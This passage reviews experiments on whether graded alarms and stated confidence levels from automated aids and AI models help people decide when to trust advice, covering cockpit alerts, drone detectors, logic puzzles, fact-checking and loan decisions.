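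An ideal user would ignore the two-level alarm, because only 43% of its alerts were true and a needless repair lost as many points as a missed fault. The three-level alarm was useful because more than half of its red alerts were true, but fewer than half of its yellow ones. The icing aid's confidence levels also fell on either side of 50%. An ideal user would gain nothing more from the four-level alarm, because it could change only the decision about amber alerts, which were true exactly half the time.

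The fourth level helped the students by leading them to behave more consistently. With the two-level alarm, they repaired some containers and not others, although they could not tell which red alerts were true. The alarm's own d′ was 1.7, and someone who obeyed every alert would have matched it. At the estimated error rates, students reached a d′ of only about 0.6 with two levels, 1.2 with three and 1.6 with four. Most of this improvement came from students discarding less of the alarm's information.

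Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students treated the four-level alarm almost like a two-level one, responding to most red and amber alerts and ignoring the yellow ones. A two-level alarm that sounded only on stronger evidence might therefore work just as well.

A later experiment from the same laboratory tested this with 60 students and added a stricter two-level alarm, whose alerts were true about 69% of the time. The stricter alarm gave the best results. Students who used it had the highest d′ and missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the others did. All of them followed it completely. The four-level alarm reliably improved d′ over the original two-level alarm, but the three-level alarm did not. None of the graded alarms improved performance on the ordering task.

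So for people with no evidence of their own, graded levels partly made up for a badly placed cutoff. Designers may still prefer them, because a stricter alarm misses more real faults and few companies would want to be held responsible for those misses.

The right number of levels also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If a missed fault were three times as serious as a needless repair, a repair would be worthwhile whenever an alert was true more than 25% of the time. The three-level alarm's yellow alerts are true more often than that, so an ideal user would respond to all its alerts and do no better than with the original two-level alarm. The four-level alarm would still help, since only 18% of its yellow alerts were true.

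### Three alert levels in the cockpit

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments in which graded alerts brought no general benefit. In each, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, much as a pilot holds an aircraft on course. They also watched a traffic display, where a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and had to click on any that would come within three miles of their own aircraft.

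Each pilot used a two-level and a three-level alert, in visual and auditory versions. The tracking task was either easy or hard. In the first experiment, the two-level alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms among 80 aircraft. In the second, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms.

In the first experiment, pilots' d′ for conflicts was about the same with both kinds of alert. Tracking was worse with the three-level alert (average error 282 versus 265), mostly in the visual version. In the second experiment, the kind of alert had no overall effect on d′, but the three-level alert lowered it when tracking was hard.

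The speed results also went against the idea that graded alerts help most under pressure. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with the three-level alert when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. In the second, the visual version slowed them down only when tracking was hard. Wickens and Colcombe note that, in contrast, Sorkin and colleagues had found that a graded alert improved decisions when tracking was hard.

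The alerts help explain the poor results. The middle alert level appeared only when an aircraft would pass at three miles, which counted as a conflict, or at four miles, which didn't. These were the hardest cases for the pilots to judge. The published counts show how often there was a conflict at each alert level.

| | Experiment 1, two levels | Experiment 1, three levels | Experiment 2, two levels | Experiment 2, three levels |
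|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 78% | 81% | 72% | 71% |
| Middle alert | | 48% | | 50% |
| No alert | 29% | 28% | 18% | 14% |

A third level made the cockpit's conflict alert hardly any more trustworthy, whereas in the chemical plant it raised the share of red alerts that were correct from 43% to 88%. The cockpit's middle alert was no better than chance, so it gave pilots no reason to favour either answer. Someone who followed the two-level alert would have misjudged 25% of the aircraft in each experiment. With the three-level alert, they would have misjudged 29% in the first experiment and 30% in the second, however they treated the middle alert.

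The middle alert marked the cases most in need of a check, but these were also the cases where an immediate check was least likely to succeed, which is the problem of shared difficulty. Pilots could wait for the aircraft to come closer, which would make the judgment easier, but they would then have to divide their attention between tasks for longer.

The pilots also had good evidence of their own. In the second experiment their d′ was about 3.4, compared with about 1.5 for the alert. An alert that is much less accurate than its user can still help by drawing attention to the display, but a two-level alert does that as well.

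Colcombe's thesis covers four related experiments, some with a memory task instead of tracking. More false alarms made people worse at the second task, and graded alerts did not offset this effect. In the 2007 article, by contrast, tracking was better in the experiment with more false alarms. Graded alerts did not bring the expected benefit in either work.

### Likelihood stated in advance

A designer can also state the likelihoods before the task begins. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of doing so. Sixty people steered a simulated swarm of drones and looked for a person in photographs the drones sent back. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. A detector sounded an alert when it recognised a threat.

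Each person learned one kind of fact about the detector, which stayed on the screen throughout:

- how often it was right overall
- how often it was right when it sounded and when it stayed silent, which researchers call its predictive values
- its hit and correct rejection rates, meaning how many threats it caught and how many harmless cases it left alone.

A detector's hit rate can differ a lot from the share of its alerts that are true. The less reliable of the two detectors in the experiment caught 13 of 15 threats, a hit rate of 87%. But it also gave 11 false alarms, so only 13 of its 24 alerts, or 54%, were true. To calculate this share from the hit rate, a person also needs to know the false alarm rate and how common threats are. Participants had to estimate how common threats were.

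The predictive values come closest to a confidence cue, because the probability changes with the detector's verdict. The table shows the results for the less reliable detector. The second column gives the share of silent trials on which people neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat.

| What people knew | Trusted silence | Detection accuracy | Tracking error | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
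| Predictive values | 84% | 86% | 58 | 11.0 |
| Overall reliability | 47% | 84% | 60 | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 85% | 68 | 9.9 |

Knowing the predictive values made people far more willing to trust the absence of an alert, which was correct 92% of the time. The kind of information did not reliably change how well they detected threats or how often they acted on an alert without checking. Across both detectors, people who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest tracking and total scores. Du and colleagues conclude that people used the detector mainly to manage their attention, and that this benefited tracking, the task the detector didn't assist.

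Every group in the experiment received some information, so it can't show whether stating likelihoods is better than leaving people to learn from experience. It does show that a poorly chosen number can waste people's attention. People can't judge from a hit rate of 87% alone whether to trust the detector when it is silent, though most would find the figure reassuring.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, had people supervise a highly automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks. Some of them saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin. They also seemed more aware of the situation and better understood that the system could fail. The result supports using a cue to direct attention back to the road, but the drivers did not have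 to accept or reject a recommendation, so it doesn't show whether a cue helps people recognise wrong advice.

### Second task or error rate

The second task and the error rate at low confidence could both explain why confidence cues helped in some experiments and not in others. The table compares four of these experiments.

| Experiment | Second task | Share right or true at the lower or middle level | Effect on decisions |
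|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | Flying the aircraft | 25% | Fewer errors and stalls |
| Chemical plant, three levels, no checking | Ordering chemicals | 29% | Fewer wrong decisions |
| Cockpit traffic | Tracking | 48–50% | No general gain |
| Vehicle missions | None | 60% | No measurable gain |

The successful experiments had both a second task and a lower level that was usually wrong, so they can't separate the two explanations. The cockpit experiments partly can, because they had a demanding second task but a middle level that was right about half the time. Decisions did not improve in those experiments, so a second task alone is not enough to improve them.

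The chemical plant results support the same conclusion. When people could check the containers, the graded alarm no longer reduced wrong decisions, even though they still had a second task. Accuracy depended on whether people had other evidence and whether the levels fell on opposite sides of the break-even point, which was 50% here.

The evidence lacks an experiment with a single task, a lower confidence level at which the aid is usually wrong, and a control group that receives advice without confidence levels. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) came close, but its control trials gave no advice. In it, 41 students looked for a target in radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and then an aid stated 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that the image contained a target, and these figures were accurate.

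With the clearer images, students reported a target on 77%, 52% and 34% of the trials when the stated confidence was 75%, 50% and 25%. They followed the stated confidence closely, which was not the best way to use it. False alarms rose with confidence, from 26% to 63%. Calculated from the published averages, d′ was about 0.6 at both 75% and 50% confidence and about 0.9 at 25%, so high confidence did not help students see the target. They were right on about two-thirds of the trials, and someone could have done about as well without looking at the images by answering "target" at 75%, "no target" at 25% and guessing at 50%.

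A level below the break-even point therefore makes a cue more valuable, but people may still use it inefficiently. Pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice may have done better than these students because they followed a firm rule. The students instead matched their answers to the stated probability, as users of the original two-level alarm did in the chemical plant.

In other studies, more of the gains came from the second task. People with the three-level alarm completed more orders in one experiment, and people who knew the drone detector's predictive values tracked better than those who knew only its hit and correct rejection rates. Neither gain depended on better detection. However, two later tests of graded alarms in the chemical plant found no gain in orders, and the three-level cockpit alert made tracking worse.

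Adding a second task to the vehicle experiment would test the attention explanation more directly. The "somewhat confident" advice would still be right 60% of the time, so rejecting it unchecked would still be a mistake. But if students had time to check only half of the missions, the label would show them where 80% of the errors were.

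## Experiments with advice from AI models

Some of the largest gains linked to confidence cues come from experiments in which people received advice from an AI, or from a script they believed was an AI. The gains were large when the stated confidence separated right advice from wrong advice well, and small or absent when it didn't. People followed confident advice more often in both cases.

In many of these experiments, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. Only the cases where their first answer differed from the advice show whether they accepted it.

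### Logic puzzles with three confidence labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering, people saw a suggested answer and an Italian label meaning that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

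The researchers called a trial "calibrated" if the advice was right and given with high confidence, or wrong and given with only slight confidence. They called the opposite pairings "miscalibrated".

| Trials | Puzzles | Change in accuracy after advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 8 | +20 points (18 to 23) |
| Miscalibrated | 7 | +2 points (0 to 4) |

The other five puzzles had the medium label.

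The 20-point gain is measured from people's own first answers, so it combines any effect of the labels with the benefit of seeing advice from an aid about twice as accurate as they were. No group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't separate the two. A user also couldn't pick out the calibrated trials, because that requires knowing the correct answers. The label suited the advice on only 8 of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, barely more often than chance. If each kind of trial contained about as much right advice as wrong, advice labelled high and advice labelled low were each right about half the time.

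People nevertheless responded strongly to the labels. Fregosi and colleagues report acceptance as ratios of odds, which correspond to roughly these percentages. The percentages are given as ranges because the formula can be read in different ways.

| Label | Initially wrong, switched to right advice | Initially right, misled by wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 58–65% | 32–40% |
| Medium | 41–45% | 7–21% |
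| Low | 14–29% | 12–27% |

A formula from Berger and colleagues shows how these rates produce the published gains:

final accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

p_H is the person's accuracy without the AI, and p_AI is the AI's accuracy. HR and FAR are the shares of right and wrong advice that people adopt after initially disagreeing with it. With p_H at 26%, p_AI at 50% and the midpoint of each range in the table, accuracy rises by about 20 points on the calibrated trials and 3 on the miscalibrated ones.

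Accepting every suggestion would have given 50% accuracy. Participants gained an average of about 12 percentage points on the 15 puzzles with high or low labels, which would raise someone's accuracy from 26% to 38%. They probably lost the most accuracy by rejecting correct advice marked "slightly confident", since advice with that label was still likely to be better than their own answers.

The results of the vehicle experiment look similar when its missions are sorted the same way. The next table uses the acceptance rates of students with and without labels.

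| Vehicle missions | Share of missions | Right decisions without labels | Right decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label suited the advice | 65% | 83.4% | 85.8% |
| Label didn't suit the advice | 35% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| All | 100% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The labels helped on the missions where they suited the advice and hurt on the others, so they had little net effect. The puzzle study and the vehicle experiment therefore don't contradict each other. People tended to follow confident advice in both, but only the vehicle experiment compared advice with and without labels.

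### Calibration and discrimination

Fregosi and colleagues apply the term "calibrated" to single trials. The vehicle labels were perfectly calibrated over many trials, but 35% of those missions would count as miscalibrated in the puzzle study, because advice with an accurate 60% label is wrong 40% of the time.

Discrimination, which *Beyond Accuracy* calls metacognitive sensitivity, is a separate property. Its usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen piece of right advice carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is useless for finding errors, and an AUC of 1 means it separates right and wrong advice perfectly. Each of the four imaginary aids below is right on 75 of 100 recommendations.

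| Confidence shown | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 75% every time | Yes | 0.50 |
| 90% on half the advice and 60% on the rest, both accurate | Yes | 0.70 |
| The same two groups, marked 99% and 95% | No | 0.70 |
| 99% on all right advice, 98% on all wrong advice | No | 1.00 |

The first decision aid's confidence figure is accurate but doesn't help users find its errors. The last aid is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could reject every error. A designer can fix calibration by converting the stated numbers into accurate ones, while improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. A word such as "highly" has no calibration until someone assigns it a number.

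*Beyond Accuracy* also reports an experiment that varied discrimination directly. The 110 participants watched moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, could revise their own answer, and learned which colour was correct. Each person did 100 trials with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Model's prediction |
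|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies the paper's formula to each group's starting accuracy:

accuracy = h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + d)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2

Here h is the person's own accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy, and logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. The distance between the AI's confidence distributions for right and wrong answers is d, and the AUC equals Φ(d/√2). The first part of the formula covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers right answers that the AI gives with enough confidence to follow. The prediction assumes that people are equally sure of all their own answers. It isn't a strict upper limit, because someone who knows when they are guessing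 can exceed it.

The group whose AI had an AUC of 0.50 is almost a control group, because that AI's confidence carried no information. Compared with that group, people were about 2 points more accurate when their AI had an AUC of 0.76 (95% interval roughly −3 to +7) and 11 points more accurate when it had an AUC of 0.99. The vehicle labels had an AUC of only 0.70, so this experiment suggests that they would also produce a small gain. The dot task had further advantages, since its users were less accurate than most of the AIs and received feedback on every trial.

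The less accurate AI in the last row was no better than its users, but its confidence score almost always showed them when to trust it. Its users ended up as accurate as people who had the 66% AI with an equally good score, and more accurate than people in the other three rows.

Language models' confidence often discriminates much less well between right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50 on deception-detection tasks. They also tested rules that used the AI's and people's confidence to choose automatically between their answers. The best rule raised accuracy across the main test set from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. There was little to gain, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

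### What people do when the AI is unsure

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people judged eight claims, each shown with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. The AI was right as often at low certainty as at high certainty (above 50%), so its certainty could not help people find its errors. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study.

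People could use the AI's verdict or choose to "do more research".

| AI advice | Share of verdicts people used |
|---|---|
| Right | 73% |
| Wrong | 36% |
| High certainty | 63% |
| Low certainty | 47% |

People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones moderately well (the averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.0). They also used verdicts 16 percentage points more often when certainty was high, although this couldn't help them on average. The published rates don't separate verdicts by both certainty and correctness, so they can't show whether people judged uncertain verdicts better or worse than certain ones.

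Participants' skill probably came mainly from the documents. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In pre-tests, when people were asked only whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

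One group also saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the documents. The explanation didn't reliably change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. d′, calculated from the averages, was close to 1.0 in this group, in a group that saw an explanation of the verdict, and in a group that saw no real explanation.

Xu and colleagues instead showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least sure. On the 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

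| Questions | Gain from seeing two answers |
|---|---|
| AI's first answer right | 17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI's first answer wrong | 5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right, and some used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. But on average, wrong first answers did not make people less accurate than they were alone. Because the AI was wrong on most of these questions, the uncertain 5.3-point gain accounts for about a third of the total improvement. The study therefore shows that a second answer helps less when the first is wrong, but not that the second answer does harm.

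### Words, percentages and traffic lights

A language model can state its confidence in its own words or on a numerical scale, and the format can change how often it expresses doubt. In one model examined in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), false certainty appeared in 14% of uncertain cases when the model used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. On the scale, it gave the highest rating, 5, in almost every case.

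*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested weaker models on hard questions with ten options. The models were right 16–29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. With some versions of the prompt, many answers contained no readable confidence figure. Neither study tested how people respond, but both suggest that designers should check a model's confidence statements against its errors before showing them to users.

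Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested advice that came with numerical confidence. Participants answered ten logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 got right and four that it got wrong. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw the probability it gave to each option.

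| | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct wrong advice, people had to reject it and find the right answer. The probabilities seem to have made people warier of all the advice, right or wrong, and left accuracy almost unchanged. With only 20 people in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

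Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw probabilities reached 60.5% accuracy, while people without any AI help reached 24.6%. The researchers later calculated that accuracy on the same puzzles would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart and the person's answer otherwise. They chose this rule after the experiment, so the figure may be somewhat too high, but the probabilities evidently held information that people hadn't used. The dot experiments with numerical ratings had shown a similar gap between people's accuracy and what they could have achieved with the advice.

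Colours group a range of numbers into one category, and the result depends on where the boundaries are. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people match customer emails to prepared replies. An AI ranked eight replies for each email and marked them with either decimals or traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right reply second.

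| Decimals for the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 66% | 88% |
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow, red | 96% | 84% |

(The article is inconsistent about which email the second row describes, but decimals did better on both candidates.)

When both replies were yellow, the colours favoured neither, and people had to choose for themselves. When the right reply was red, the colour gave people a reason to reject it. The same colour scheme can therefore help or harm, depending on the case. The study can't show that either format is better in general, because these are only two emails with different content and every group had confidence information.

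### Calibrated coarsening

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, worked out where such boundaries should go. Coarsening means replacing a detailed signal with a few categories. This removes information, so it would never benefit a perfectly rational user, but it can benefit a biased user if the categories lead them to the decision a rational person would have made.

Suppose a loan officer's own reading of an application suggests a 40% chance of repayment, and an AI's independent score suggests 65%. If the two outcomes are equally common beforehand, combining the two estimates gives odds of (0.4/0.6) × (0.65/0.35), or 1.24 to 1, in favour of repayment, so the officer should approve the loan. An officer who gives the AI half the weight it deserves multiplies by only the square root of its odds, gets 0.91 to 1, and refuses the loan.

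If the officer sees only "above 50%", and scores above 50% average 80%, the officer can treat the message as an 80% score, which gives odds of 1.33 to 1, and approves. The message helps here because it groups a score that the officer would have underrated with higher scores. But the officer would also approve at a score of 52%, when refusal would be right. Coarsening the scores helps if it corrects more decisions than it makes wrong.

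Dreyfuss and Hoong's model allows almost any bias, as long as a higher score never makes the officer think repayment is less likely. Two categories are always the best choice if the designer knows what the officer has concluded from the application and the officer interprets categories reasonably consistently. Under these conditions, two categories are strictly better than the full score when the officer's beliefs are biased.

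In practice, the designer doesn't know the officer's own conclusion. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best cut point is then close to the "AI-only boundary", the score at which someone who saw nothing else would be indifferent between approving and refusing. This holds under two main conditions:

- A small change in the cut point has little effect on who follows the message.
- The cases in which officers follow the message are similar to the full set of cases.

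This boundary is the break-even point from the signal detection calculations, which is 50% if a bad loan loses as much money as a good one earns.

The researchers tested the method on 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists made 60 decisions on real applications and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct one. They saw no AI signal, the full score, or a message stating whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The model predicted that the 50% threshold would work best.

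Accuracy with the 50% message was 6 percentage points higher than with no AI and 4 points higher than with the full score, so the full score added only about 2 points. The 50% message also beat the 30% and 70% messages, so the gain depended on where the cutoff was, not just on having fewer categories. Specialists made decisions about 7% faster with the 50% message than with the full score. In a separate choice task, more than half preferred a two-category message or no AI to the full score.

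Specialists differed widely in how they used the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting a cut point for each specialist would move about 45% of them to a different threshold and add another 2.5 points. That figure is a prediction from their statistical model, not a test result.

These results don't show that two confidence labels are better than plain advice. An aid that recommends one of two options has already reduced its signal to two categories, split at 50%. Adding "somewhat" and "highly" restores some of the lost detail. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, the vehicle labels of 60% and 90% are both above the 50% boundary, so a cut between them is well placed only if accepting wrong advice is the worse mistake. The chemical-plant results also fit this account, since a two-level alarm with a better cutoff did better than alarms with more levels.

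The loan experiment also favoured coarsening because the specialists had no useful information that the AI's score lacked, so an ideal user would have followed the score alone. The students in the vehicle experiment, however, could do better than their aid. A user who can do this needs to know how strong the aid's evidence is to weigh it against their own, and a coarse message hides that strength.

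The benefit may also depend on the task or the users. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that Agarwal and colleagues found no advantage of coarsened scores over the full AI score in a fact-checking study with online participants. That study used a different kind of coarsening, in which people saw the average score for each category.

### More detail about the advice

Designers can also show users more of the basis for the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined a photograph of the car with its specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photograph and the specifications.

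The combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree didn't change their decisions. Showing people whether the assessments agreed did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

The design partly explains this result. Agreement did not indicate whether an assessment was correct, so people could benefit only by checking each assessment against their own view of the car. The same display would be more informative in a system where disagreement did signal errors, though people who ignored disagreement would still miss the warning.

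Written explanations raised accuracy in this study, but they too did so by making people follow the advice more often, which helps when 75% of the advice is right.

Explanations can help more in some tasks. On the law school questions, people who saw ChatGPT-5's reasoning accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were higher than with the answer alone, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. On the visual puzzles, people who saw explanations from another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any format. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the best kind of support depends on the task. Readers can check a verbal argument line by line, but may find it harder to compare a written account of a visual pattern with the picture.
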